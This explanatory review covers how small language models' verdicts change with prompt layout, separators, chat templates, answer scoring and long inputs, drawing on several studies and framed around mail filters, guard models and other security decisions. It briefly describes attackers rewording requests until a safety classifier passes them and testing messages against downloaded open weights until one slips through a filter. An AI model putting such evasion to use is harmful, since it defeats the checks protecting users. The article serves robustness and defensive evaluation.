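# Robustness of small language models to prompt formatting and long inputs

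## Small language models and the decisions they are given

A small language model is one that runs on a single consumer or workstation graphics card, or on a device such as a laptop or phone. Most have fewer than about 15 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Like a large model, a small one produces an answer by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next fragment of text is, given the text so far.

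Small models cost so little to run that an organisation can use one on every message, alert or request it handles and let the model's answer determine what happens next. This depends on the answer staying the same when nothing relevant has changed. But a small model's answer can change with punctuation or layout, its reasoning fails under particular stresses, and text early in a long input can lose its effect on the answer.

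### What counts as small

Researchers have not agreed on how small a language model must be to count as small. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building small models into a mobile app, puts the usual limit at 3 billion parameters. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reviews literature that applies the label "tiny" to models of 30 million parameters and also to models of 1.5 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues against any fixed number, because hardware improves and a parameter count soon goes out of date. It instead counts a model as small if it runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve its user. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also defines small models by hardware. A ceiling of 15 billion parameters is a compromise that is useful for sorting results and roughly matches what one graphics card holds comfortably.

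Memory links the two kinds of definition. Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, which shrinks the model but may make it less accurate. At 8 bits, each parameter takes one byte, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 70 GB (*Bridging the Digital Divide*, 2025). At 4 bits, it needs half that. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to devices on sale. An entry-level Android phone has 4 GB of memory, and a model can use perhaps half of it, enough for 3.2 billion parameters at 4 bits. A high-end consumer graphics card has 32 GB, and a model can use about 85% of it.

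A mixture-of-experts model can be small in computation but large in memory, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) covers Alibaba's newest model for local use, which has 35 billion parameters and activates about 3 billion of them per token. It needs about as much computation per token as a 3-billion-parameter model, but all 35 billion parameters must be held in memory. At 4 bits per parameter, they take up about 17.5 GB, which is too much for a phone or most laptops but fits easily on a workstation card.

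Three families with fairly recent releases cover most of the range below 15 billion parameters. Google DeepMind described its Gemma 4 models in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and Lacombe and Martins presented the 12-billion-parameter version as a model for laptops in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (2026). Quantization shrinks that version from 24 GB to 7.65 GB. Alibaba released its small Qwen3.5 models in March 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026). Mistral documented its own series in *Ministral 3* (2026).

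| Family | Sizes up to 15B parameters | Advertised context window, in tokens | Written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 2.3B, 4.5B, 12B | 128K for the two smallest, up to 256K for 12B | A switch in one model |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B | 262K | A switch in one model |
| Ministral 3 | 3B, 8B, 14B | 256K, or 128K for the reasoning versions | Separate versions |

Google DeepMind gives the two smallest Gemma sizes as "effective" parameter counts, which leave out the models' large embedding tables (lists of numbers that the model looks up for each fragment of text). With those tables included, the models have 5 and 8 billion parameters. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, at 3.8 billion parameters, and IBM's Granite 3.3, at 8 billion, are older but still appear in current research. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) includes both among the sixteen models it tests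 for deductive reasoning.

The context window is the largest number of tokens, or text fragments, that a model or its serving software accepts at once. The software's limit can be lower than the model's. Google DeepMind advertises up to 256K tokens for Gemma 4, but *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) ran the models with a server maximum of 32,768, an eighth of that. Longer windows take more memory, so an operator with one modest graphics card has good reason to set a lower limit too. A model also may not use everything that fits in the window.

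### From a request to a verdict

Suppose a mail filter asks a small model to classify an incoming message with one word, either malicious or benign. The filter creates the prompt by inserting the message into a fixed text that contains the instructions and the two permitted answers. The prompt format is the prompt's layout, as distinct from its meaning, and consists of the separators, casing, spacing, option labels and markup. For example, "Message:" and "MESSAGE -" in front of the same email are two formats of one prompt.

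Next the software wraps the prompt in the chat template, the fixed markers that enclose system, user and assistant text in the format used in the model's training. Gemma 4 has one marker to open a turn, followed by the speaker's name, and another to close it. It also needs a marker at the very start of the input. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* warns developers to add this marker as a special token and not to type it out, since the tokenizer would treat the typed characters as ordinary text. A mistake like this may not cause an error message, and the model will still answer, but from an input unlike those it was trained on.

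The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, digits or single characters. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 4's vocabulary has 262,000 entries and Ministral 3's has 131,000. Gemma's tokenizer preserves whitespace, so an extra space that a reader would overlook changes the sequence of numbers the model receives.

Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 are both transformers, networks that pass the tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has a list of numbers to represent it, and the layer updates that list with information from earlier tokens. The mechanism for this is attention. For the token at position $i$ the layer computes a query vector $q_i$. For each token $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The weight of token $j$ in the update of token $i$ is then

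$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In words: the product of query and key measures how well the two match, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps these scores in a moderate range. The exponential makes every score positive and widens the gaps between them. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. (This way of turning scores into shares has the name softmax.) The layer finally adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A fourth token would have to take its share from those three.

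Attention is more complicated in real models. Ministral 3 runs 32 attention computations in parallel in each layer. In Gemma 4, only one layer in six (one in five in the smallest model) attends to the whole input, while the others cover a sliding window of nearby tokens. Alibaba's Qwen4 model combines linear and sparse attention, two substitutes for full attention that require less computation.

After the last layer, the model assigns a score to every entry in the vocabulary, and a second softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Greedy decoding and probability ranking are the two common ways to get a decision from these probabilities. Greedy decoding generates an answer by taking the most probable token at each step. Probability ranking chooses the allowed answer to which the model gives the highest probability, without free generation.

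Ranking the labels by probability and letting the model generate its answer can give different answers. For example, if the first token of the answer has probability 0.45 for "This", 0.30 for "Malicious" and 0.20 for "Benign" (invented figures), ranking gives "Malicious", but greedy decoding starts with "This" and may well continue to "This message looks benign". *Punching Above Their Weight* reports that multiple-choice results in general depend heavily on how the evaluator extracts the answer, so it lists scores for generated labels and ranked probabilities separately.

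When the model generates text, a parser still has to find the label in it. Islam and colleagues asked for one of three words on a new line. Their parser deleted any written-out reasoning, took the last permitted word that stood on its own, and recorded a parse failure if there was none. *Less Is More* reports that small models asked for JSON, a structured format that other programs can read, may put it inside code markup, translate the field names or stop halfway; sometimes the structure is valid but the values in it are wrong. A benchmark can set unreadable answers aside, but a mail filter has to do something with every message, so its operator must decide beforehand whether an unreadable verdict lets the message through or holds it back.

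Much also depends on whether a model answers directly, as instruction-tuned models learn to do, or writes out intermediate steps first, as reasoning-tuned models do. Mistral trains the two types separately from the same base model, using worked solutions and reinforcement learning for the reasoning version. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 each combine both modes in a single model, as does *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model whose reasoning mode is a flag in the chat template. Changing one template setting can therefore make a model reason first instead of answering directly.

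Reasoning also makes answers longer and less predictable in length. Qwen3.5's 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models each produced more than 200 million tokens across Artificial Analysis's standard tests. Mistral's first attempt at a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model repeated itself and sometimes never stopped, so the company had to train it on a larger reasoning model's outputs. A filter that cuts off such an answer at a token limit gets no verdict.

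### Decisions that bear on security

A decision role is security-relevant when the model's output triggers or blocks an action, the harmful case is rare, and someone may shape the input to get the answer they want. A mail filter meets all three conditions because it delivers or withholds messages, few messages are attacks, and attackers write the text it judges. A safety classifier, also called a guard model, labels a chatbot's prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and users who want forbidden content can reword a request until it passes. An alert triager sorts the warnings that security software raises and closes those that look harmless, but an intruder may control file names or log entries that appear in them. An access decider approves or refuses requests to open a file or run a command, often based on a justification that the requester wrote. A model that summarises meeting notes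 usually meets none of these conditions, and an occasional odd answer does little harm.

Cost favours small models in these roles, because the model has to read everything, nearly all of it harmless, to find the little that matters. Mistral's *Ministral 3 14B* (2025) lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens. At that rate, a million messages a day of 500 tokens each would cost about $100 a day. A model at 25 times the price would cost $2,500 a day for the same traffic.

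Latency matters because a person or program is usually waiting for the verdict. *Bridging the Digital Divide* found few consumer devices that could run a model above 4 billion parameters at more than 10 tokens per second. Those measurements are from 2025 and newer devices will do better, but long outputs will still take much longer than short ones. At 10 tokens per second, a one-word verdict takes a fraction of a second once the model has read the prompt, whereas 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 100 seconds. For filtering live traffic, this favours a small model that answers directly, even if a slower one would judge better.

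Privacy is another reason to run a small model locally. Mail, security logs and access requests contain names, internal addresses and sometimes passwords, and many organisations cannot or will not send them to an outside company. A local model keeps this data on the organisation's own machines and doesn't need special hardware. Islam and colleagues ran their smaller models on one consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. But when a model's weights are open, an attacker who guesses which model a filter uses can also download it and test messages on their own computer until one gets through.

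Three measures describe how well a model does in such a role. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the model flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. If 10 of 1,000 messages are malicious, and a filter flags 8 of those 10 along with 99 of the 990 harmless ones, its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Its precision is 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%, so more than nine in ten of the messages sent for review are harmless.

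Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 89.9% for this filter. A filter that called every message benign would reach 99% but catch no malicious messages. Small changes in the number of malicious messages caught matter most, yet they barely affect accuracy. If a new prompt layout made the filter miss two more malicious messages, accuracy would fall from 89.9% to 89.7%, while recall would fall from 80% to 60%.

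## How much formatting changes a small model's answers

If a new prompt layout makes a filter miss a few more attacks, its accuracy barely changes, so the operator could easily overlook the harm. Researchers measure how much layout can change a model's answers by giving it the same questions in many equivalent formats and comparing the scores.

### Measuring the spread

The experimenter first fixes everything except the layout: the model, the questions, the wording of the instructions and the way of reading off the answer. The next step is to list several possible values for each component of the layout, such as casing, separators, spacing and option labels. Every combination of values makes one format. Here is one question in two formats:

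```
Message: Your parcel is waiting. Confirm your address.
Options: (A) malicious (B) benign
Verdict:
```

```
MESSAGE - Your parcel is waiting. Confirm your address.
OPTIONS - 1) malicious || 2) benign
VERDICT -
```

Two versions of a prompt can contain the same message and offer the same two answers in the same order, but differ in formatting. Combining 3 casings, 5 separators, 4 spacings and 4 styles of option label would give 240 formats, and running 1,000 questions in each would take 240,000 model calls. Experimenters therefore often test only a sample of formats, or vary one component and keep the rest fixed.

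The model then answers every question in every format, which gives one accuracy $A_f$ for each format $f$. The spread is the best of these scores minus the worst:

$$S = \max_f A_f - \min_f A_f$$

The standard deviation describes how far the scores typically lie from their average $\bar{A}$ over all $n$ formats:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_f (A_f - \bar{A})^2}$$

Sclar and colleagues popularized this kind of measurement in 2024 with a method named FormatSpread. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), the method varies only incidental choices such as separators, casing and spacing, and it found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning. Because 76 points is the largest gap found, we can't infer the typical gap from it.

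The spread also depends on how many formats a study tests, because adding a format can widen the gap between the best and worst scores but never narrow it. If format scores followed a bell curve, the spread would average about 2.3 standard deviations with 5 formats and about 4.1 with 30. Studies that test different numbers of formats may therefore report different spreads for equally sensitive models.

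A small spread in accuracy between formats doesn't guarantee stable answers. Suppose a filter gets 90% of 1,000 messages right in each of two formats, but makes its 100 mistakes on different messages each time. The spread is zero, yet the verdict changes on 200 messages. The share of inputs whose verdict changes when only the format, wording or surrounding text changes is called the flip rate, and here it is 20%.

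Sadrieh's experiments suggest that such hidden changes are common. He fine-tuned four models and tested them on 11 datasets they had not seen in training, with 5 to 15 human-written versions of each prompt. For each dataset, he compared the gap between the best and worst prompt versions overall with the gap on individual examples. On average, 54% of the variation on individual examples did not follow any fixed ranking of the versions, as a version that helped with one example hurt with another. The share was 15% on one dataset, where a few versions did badly on nearly every example, and above 70% on two others. His versions differ in wording and structure as well as layout, so the percentage may be different for changes in punctuation alone.

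### One character between worked examples

Many prompts include a few solved examples before the question to show the model what kind of answer to give. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating these examples, testing 30 characters, including the comma, hash sign, question mark and newline. They put the examples and the question in one user message inside each model's chat template.

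The three multiple-choice benchmarks are MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge questions). The four open models all date from 2024. The table gives each spread in percentage points, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | MMLU, worst to best score | MMLU spread | ARC-Challenge spread | CommonsenseQA spread |
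|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% to 52.0% | 18.3 (3.7) | 5.8 (1.2) | 29.1 (6.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% to 65.0% | 23.5 (5.7) | 1.8 (0.4) | 5.1 (1.0) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% to 60.2% | 29.4 (6.0) | 10.5 (1.8) | 16.4 (2.9) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% to 80.2% | 16.1 (4.1) | 2.6 (0.6) | 40.0 (9.8) |

On MMLU these are very large effects. Guessing would get 25% of the four-option questions right, and Llama-3.1-8B was not far above that when an ampersand separated the examples. (Qwen's spread may be slightly larger than the table has it: Su and colleagues also list a score of 40.1% with the dollar sign, which would make it 25 points.)

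On the other two benchmarks, a single character accounts for most of the spread. Gemma scored between 79.0% and 81.4% on CommonsenseQA with 29 of the 30 characters, but only 65.0% with the question mark. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 69.7% with the newline and between 59.2% and 61.8% with the other characters. Without those two characters, the spreads would have been under 3 points and the model would have seemed stable. The MMLU scores are distributed much more evenly, so the sensitivity there isn't due to one or two unusual characters.

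Changing the character between the examples also changes which of the three smaller models scores highest. With an exclamation mark, Qwen scored 65.0% on MMLU, Gemma 60.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 48.0%. With a hash sign, Gemma led with 49.2%, and Qwen fell to 41.5%. Su and colleagues claim that the choice of character can put any model in the lead. In their MMLU scores, however, Llama-3.1-8B never leads when all three models use the same character, only when the other two use a worse one. Still, an organisation that picks its filter from a leaderboard may be picking the model that does best with the character used there.

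Su and colleagues also found the effect in sorting, which is closer to a mail filter's job than answering exam questions is. They gave Llama-3.1-8B between two and ten solved examples from Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions sorted by intent, and replaced the category names with neutral codes so that the model had to learn the categories from the examples. Accuracy ranged from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a newline separated the examples. In another task, where the model had to find a key in a list inside the prompt and return the value next to it, accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter.

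These results are for prompts with worked examples. A filter whose prompt contains only instructions and a message has no delimiter between examples, but it has many other separators that could matter. Su and colleagues also used a plain set-up that was not designed to maximize any model's performance, and answers might vary less with a more carefully built prompt.

### Format with more rules and longer inputs

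Prompts tend to grow as operators add rules after mistakes and software pastes in longer documents. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested whether the effect of format depends on this growth, using markdown, plain text, flowing prose and tables. The five models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models that Eliav ran locally with written-out reasoning switched off. The Qwen models have 27 and 35 billion parameters, well above the 15-billion ceiling for a small model, and Eliav gives no sizes for the other three. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about small models. It also has a single author and has not been peer reviewed.

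In the first experiment, each model had to write a short essay that followed 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. A program could check every rule, for example a required closing sentence, a fixed number of paragraphs or a forbidden word. Eliav ran each combination of model, rule count, format and placement 20 times, for a total of 4,800 essays. With 10 rules, the share of essays that followed every rule ranged from 59% for Qwen 27B to 94% for Sonnet 5. With 40 rules it was between 9% and 31%, and with 80 rules it was practically zero for every model in every format.

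That collapse is less dramatic than it looks, because even a model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, will satisfy all the rules in only 60% of essays with 10 rules, 13% with 40 and fewer than 2% with 80. Qwen 27B's actual figures were 59%, 9% and 0.6%. When hardly any essay is perfect in any format, the share of perfect essays is no longer a useful measure of which format is better. Eliav compared formats by the share of individual rules that the models followed.

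By this measure, format usually made little difference. Four of the models showed no consistent gap between markdown and plain text. Qwen 35B followed more rules in plain text at five of the six rule counts, with a gap of 4.8 points at 160 rules. Gemini was the exception, scoring 18.1 points lower in prose than in plain text at 40 rules. At 80 rules, it scored 10.7 points lower in prose and 15 points lower with a table. Eliav read the failed answers and found that many contained no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules.

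The position of the rules mattered about as much as their format. Moving the 160 rules from the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Haiku and 5.1 points for Qwen 35B. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini and 1.8 points for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet.

For the second experiment, Eliav generated a reference work, the Book of Veyra, with 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures, so its facts could not have been in any model's training data. Each model received a portion of the book in one of the four formats and had to find particular facts, such as the name of a star. The portions ranged from a nominal 2,000 tokens to 128,000, or to 512,000 for Sonnet and Gemini. Each score comes from 20 questions asked three times.

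Up to 64,000 tokens, all models answered at least 98% of these questions correctly in every format. Eliav reports clear differences for five combinations of model and length, none involving a Qwen model. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the spread is in percentage points.

| Model and nominal input length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
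| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 81.7 | 38.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 95.0 | 85.0 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 66.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 81.7 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256,000 tokens | 90.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 tokens | 100.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 6.7 |

The 48-point gap comes entirely from Haiku's poor result with plain text. Input length can't be the reason, since plain text was the shortest version, at about 94,000 tokens by Eliav's count against 128,000 for the table. With only 20 separate questions, the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is too wide to be an accident of sampling. Gemini's differences of 5 and 6.7 points are three and four answers out of 60, which I think is too few to support Eliav's conclusion that the ranking of formats reverses.

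Plain text was the worst format for Haiku at 128,000 tokens and the best for Sonnet at 512,000. This matched neither of the outcomes Eliav had written down as plausible before the experiment, that any clear structure would beat prose or that tables would beat everything else. Three-quarters of Sonnet's failures with markdown at 512,000 tokens were replies that it had insufficient information, rather than wrong answers in the usual sense.

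Such refusals became common with long inputs. Eliav also asked questions that contained a false statement, to see whether the models would correct it. Haiku refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% of them at 128,000. At that length, Qwen 27B refused 36% and Qwen 35B 15%. The models agreed with the false statement in at most 8.3% of answers in any condition. In 5,760 attempts, they never made up a fact when the book did not contain one, although a model that refused every question would also pass that test. For a mail filter, a refusal is another kind of unreadable verdict, so a format that increases refusals can do damage even if it produces no wrong labels.

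The same facts took 22% more tokens in prose than in plain text, 26% more in markdown and 37% more in a table. Haiku did equally well with prose and tables at 128,000 tokens, so prose was the more efficient of the two at that length.

### Whether larger models vary less

Su and colleagues argue that using a larger model doesn't solve the problem of sensitivity to format, because Llama-3.1-70B was as brittle as Llama-3.1-8B. Their figures are more mixed. The larger model had a somewhat smaller spread across formats on MMLU, less than half the spread on ARC-Challenge and a much larger one on CommonsenseQA. But the 8B model averaged only 30% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among five options gets 20%, so a change of format could not lower its score much further.

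Whether the smaller or larger model is more sensitive to formatting also depends on whether one counts correct answers or mistakes. On MMLU, the 8B model gave 35% fewer correct answers with its worst delimiter than with its best, and the 70B model gave 20% fewer. But the 70B model's mistakes rose by 81%, from 19.8% of answers to 35.8%, while the 8B model's rose by 38%. An operator who replaces a weak filter model with a strong one will have fewer mistakes overall, but a bad layout could increase them by a larger factor.

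GPT-4o, a widely used closed model from 2024, had the widest MMLU spread, at 45.6 points. Most of that spread came from two characters. Its accuracy was 33.0% with the question mark and 48.9% with the colon, but between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28. Without those two, the spread was 17.6 points, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B's. Su and colleagues could not get GPT-4o's answer probabilities, so they had to score its generated text, and some of the low scores may reflect answers that their parser misread.

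The smallest model in their study, Llama-3.2-3B, was one of the steadiest. They fine-tuned it on general instruction data for a separate experiment, and its scores across the same 30 characters then differed by only 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.2 on CommonsenseQA. Without scores from before the fine-tuning, one can't tell whether this steadiness came from the model or the training. Still, the result shows that a model with 3 billion parameters need not have a wide spread.

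Sadrieh provides evidence on the other side, comparing Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 8 billion. He measured how much the score of a single example varied across prompt versions, ignoring examples that a model failed in every version. This variance was several times higher in the two small models, whichever training method he used. However, the average gap in overall score between the best and worst prompt versions did not consistently shrink with model size. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell from 0.287 in the smaller Llama model to 0.217 in the larger one, but it was wider in the larger Qwen3 model than in the smaller one.

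Sadrieh's models differed in training method as well as size. He updated all the parameters of the small models but trained the 8-billion-parameter ones with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters. He also suspects that Qwen3-8B behaved oddly because the training left its output layer unchanged. The larger models were steadier on individual examples, but his comparison doesn't establish that their size was the reason.

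Earlier studies also give mixed results on whether larger models are less sensitive to prompt changes. Sadrieh cites Cao and colleagues (2024), who found that the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly from the 7-billion to the 70-billion version of Llama 2, from 0.133 to 0.156. Eliav cites He and colleagues (2024), who compared plain text, markdown and two data formats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found the more capable model less sensitive but still affected. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) cites an earlier study that found larger models comparatively robust to rephrased prompts.

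Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the studies changed and how they measured the effect. Su and colleagues changed one character between examples. He and colleagues changed the markup of the whole prompt, while Sadrieh, Cao and colleagues and the study in Alkaeed's review changed the wording. A larger model may well be better at recognising that two sentences mean the same thing and still be affected by an unfamiliar separator. Spread and standard deviation compare whole formats, whereas Sadrieh's variance tracks individual examples. On this evidence, I expect a larger model to make fewer mistakes and often to handle rewording better, but I would not count on its answers staying the same when the punctuation changes.

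These results also may not apply to newer models. Su and colleagues' models are from 2024, as are Sadrieh's two Llama models. Sadrieh's Qwen3 models, from 2025, are the newest below 15 billion parameters in any of these comparisons, but he retrained them from their base versions, so they differ from the models an operator would download. Eliav's measurements are from July 2026 but cover larger models. None of these experiments includes Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 or Ministral 3, and Llama, Qwen and Gemma differ too much on the same benchmark to estimate a new model's spread from an old one's.

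## Where format sensitivity comes from and what reduces it

A new layout can lower a filter's score in two ways. It may change the model's answer, making "benign" more probable than "malicious" for an email the model previously classified as malicious. Or the model may still classify the email correctly but phrase the answer differently, for example "This message is malicious" where the parser expects a single word, so the correct answer is marked wrong. A better parser fixes only the second problem.

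### Generated answers and ranked answers

Probability ranking needs no parser, so comparing it with greedy decoding on the same prompts roughly shows how much variation comes from how a model writes its answers. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, using 52 tasks from Natural Instructions, a large collection of written task descriptions with examples. Each task has two to four possible answers, and the subjects range from mathematics and text comprehension to detecting harassment.

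The formats differed in six ways: the casing of field names, the separator after them, the spacing between fields, the gap before the answer options, the numbering of the options, and the brackets or full stops around the option labels. Every prompt included two solved examples in the same format as the question. The models used greedy decoding, and their output counted as correct only if it exactly matched the correct answer after some normalisation.

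The table gives accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Each figure is the median over formats, averaged over the 52 tasks, plus or minus two standard deviations.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Probability ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 ± 0.28 | 0.58 ± 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.55 ± 0.32 | 0.66 ± 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.46 ± 0.11 | 0.46 ± 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 ± 0.13 | 0.57 ± 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |
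| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.49 ± 0.12 | 0.55 ± 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.59 ± 0.12 | 0.61 ± 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.63 ± 0.14 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |

Ranking gave steadier results for all eight models, but the size of the improvement differs a lot. For Gemma 2 2B, one standard deviation falls from 14 points to 3, and the median rises by 10 points, as one would expect if exact matching had rejected many correct answers. For Llama 3.2 1B, the median stays the same and the standard deviation falls only from 5.5 points to 4.5, so most of its variation lies in which answer it prefers. (The difference between the two columns is not purely a parsing matter, because a model that begins with an explanation can also talk itself into another answer.)

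The same figures may help explain why studies disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive to format. Under probability ranking, the largest model in each family has the smallest deviation. Under greedy decoding there is no such pattern, and Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B vary more than the smaller models in their families. Larger models seem to rank answers more consistently across formats without being any more consistent in how they write them out.

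### The argument that sensitivity is a scoring artifact

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring methods rather than the models. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three closed ones on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates for multiple-choice questions differed in the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the way the model should reply. Hua and colleagues scored the answers by conventional rules and then again using a second language model as a judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer in meaning.

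On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B scored from 25% to 90% under the conventional rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its average was 90.3% and its standard deviation was half a point. The order of the four open models also became more stable. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order under every template, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. It rose less on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 0.15 to 0.50. The judge made almost no difference on the MATH benchmark, where the conventional rules already included software that recognises equivalent expressions.

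These results seem to contradict those of Seleznyov and colleagues, because the conventional rule for multiple-choice questions was also a form of probability ranking. The prompts probably explain the difference. Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates contain no solved examples, and several ask for a whole phrase, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. If the software then compares the probabilities of the bare labels as the next token, all four are unlikely, and their probabilities are a poor guide to the model's choice. Gemma's lowest score, 25%, is what guessing would get. Seleznyov and colleagues' prompts include two solved examples that show where the answer goes and what it looks like. Ranking therefore avoids misread answers only if the prompt leads the model to put the label at the position where the software compares probabilities.

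The same problem probably inflated the spreads that Su and colleagues found when they changed one character between examples. They scored their open models by probability, so a parser can't have caused those spreads. But Llama-3.1-8B got only 42% to 48% of the ARC-Challenge questions right in their set-up, and Gemma-2-9B got 59% to 70%. Hua and colleagues used a judge and measured 83% and 90% for the same two models. Their prompts were different, but a gap this wide suggests that Su and colleagues' set-up often missed answers the models could have given.

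Some sensitivity remains even when neither a parser nor an awkward label position causes it. The standard deviations in the ranking column above are still 1.5 to 4.5 points. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) took the four Llama and Qwen3 models from Sadrieh's earlier experiments, fine-tuned each on a single template per dataset, and ranked the permitted answers by probability. On unseen datasets, the best and worst templates were still 7 to 19 points apart, though these templates differ in wording as well as layout.

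Human grading also found changes in individual answers that don't show up in the averages. Hua and colleagues had three students mark answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The researchers take this as evidence that templates have little effect, but a filter with the same figure would give different verdicts on more than a quarter of messages depending on the template. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma's correctness changed on 14% of the questions, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA Diamond, where the model must often have been guessing, its correctness changed on 48%.

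The artifact argument is therefore convincing as a criticism of benchmarks but less reassuring for someone running a mail filter, where a misread verdict can do as much harm as a wrong one. Benchmark evaluators can use a judge to recover the intended answer, but a filter has only its own parser or ranking rule, and running a larger model to interpret every reply would cost more than the filter itself.

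### Causes inside the model

Su and colleagues looked for an explanation by having Llama-3.1-8B look up a key in a list whose entries were separated by either newlines or spaces. They estimated each key's influence on the answer with feature ablation, which removes part of the input and records how the output changes. The right key's score was 25% higher with newlines than with spaces. They call this an attention score, although ablation measures influence on the output, not attention weights. The result is consistent with the idea that clear boundaries between entries make it easier for the model to single out the relevant one.

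Some delimiters may work better than others partly because models saw them more often in training. Newlines made up 67% of the delimiters that Su and colleagues counted in an open instruction-tuning dataset. But Qwen and Gemma did best on MMLU with an exclamation mark, which is unlikely to be the most common delimiter in training text.

A mismatched chat template is a more basic cause. An instruction-tuned model may continue the text instead of answering if the prompt lacks the markers used in its training. Much of the answering behaviour comes from training. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's tests, untuned Llama models largely failed to produce answers in the requested form, and the 1-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.48 (out of 1) after fine-tuning on one template per dataset.

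A prompt can fail to match a model's chat template in several ways. An operator may reuse markers from another model family, which the tokenizer then treats as ordinary text. The serving software may add a start marker that the prompt already contains. The prompt may also lack the marker that opens the model's own turn. The most probable next token may then belong to a continuation of the user's message, and probability ranking takes the label probabilities from the wrong position. Gemma 2's template has no system role, so moving a filter from Llama to Gemma 2 also requires moving the standing instructions into the user's turn.

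A faulty template affects every message in the same way, so varying the separators inside it will not reveal the fault. The operator has to compare the token sequence that reaches the model with the one the model's own template produces. Models can be sensitive to formatting even with a correct template. Su and colleagues used each model's own template throughout and still found wide spreads. They did not test a wrong template, so their experiments do not measure how much damage one does.

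Training may be another source of format sensitivity. A model learns by computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter should change to reduce the error. Sadrieh and Štefánik computed separate gradients for different templates of the same example. The gradients' average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.54. At least two templates gave opposite directions for 57% of the parameters in Llama-3.2-1B and 64% of the trainable parameters in Llama-3.1-8B. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, which depend most on the wording of the prompt, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their magnitude.

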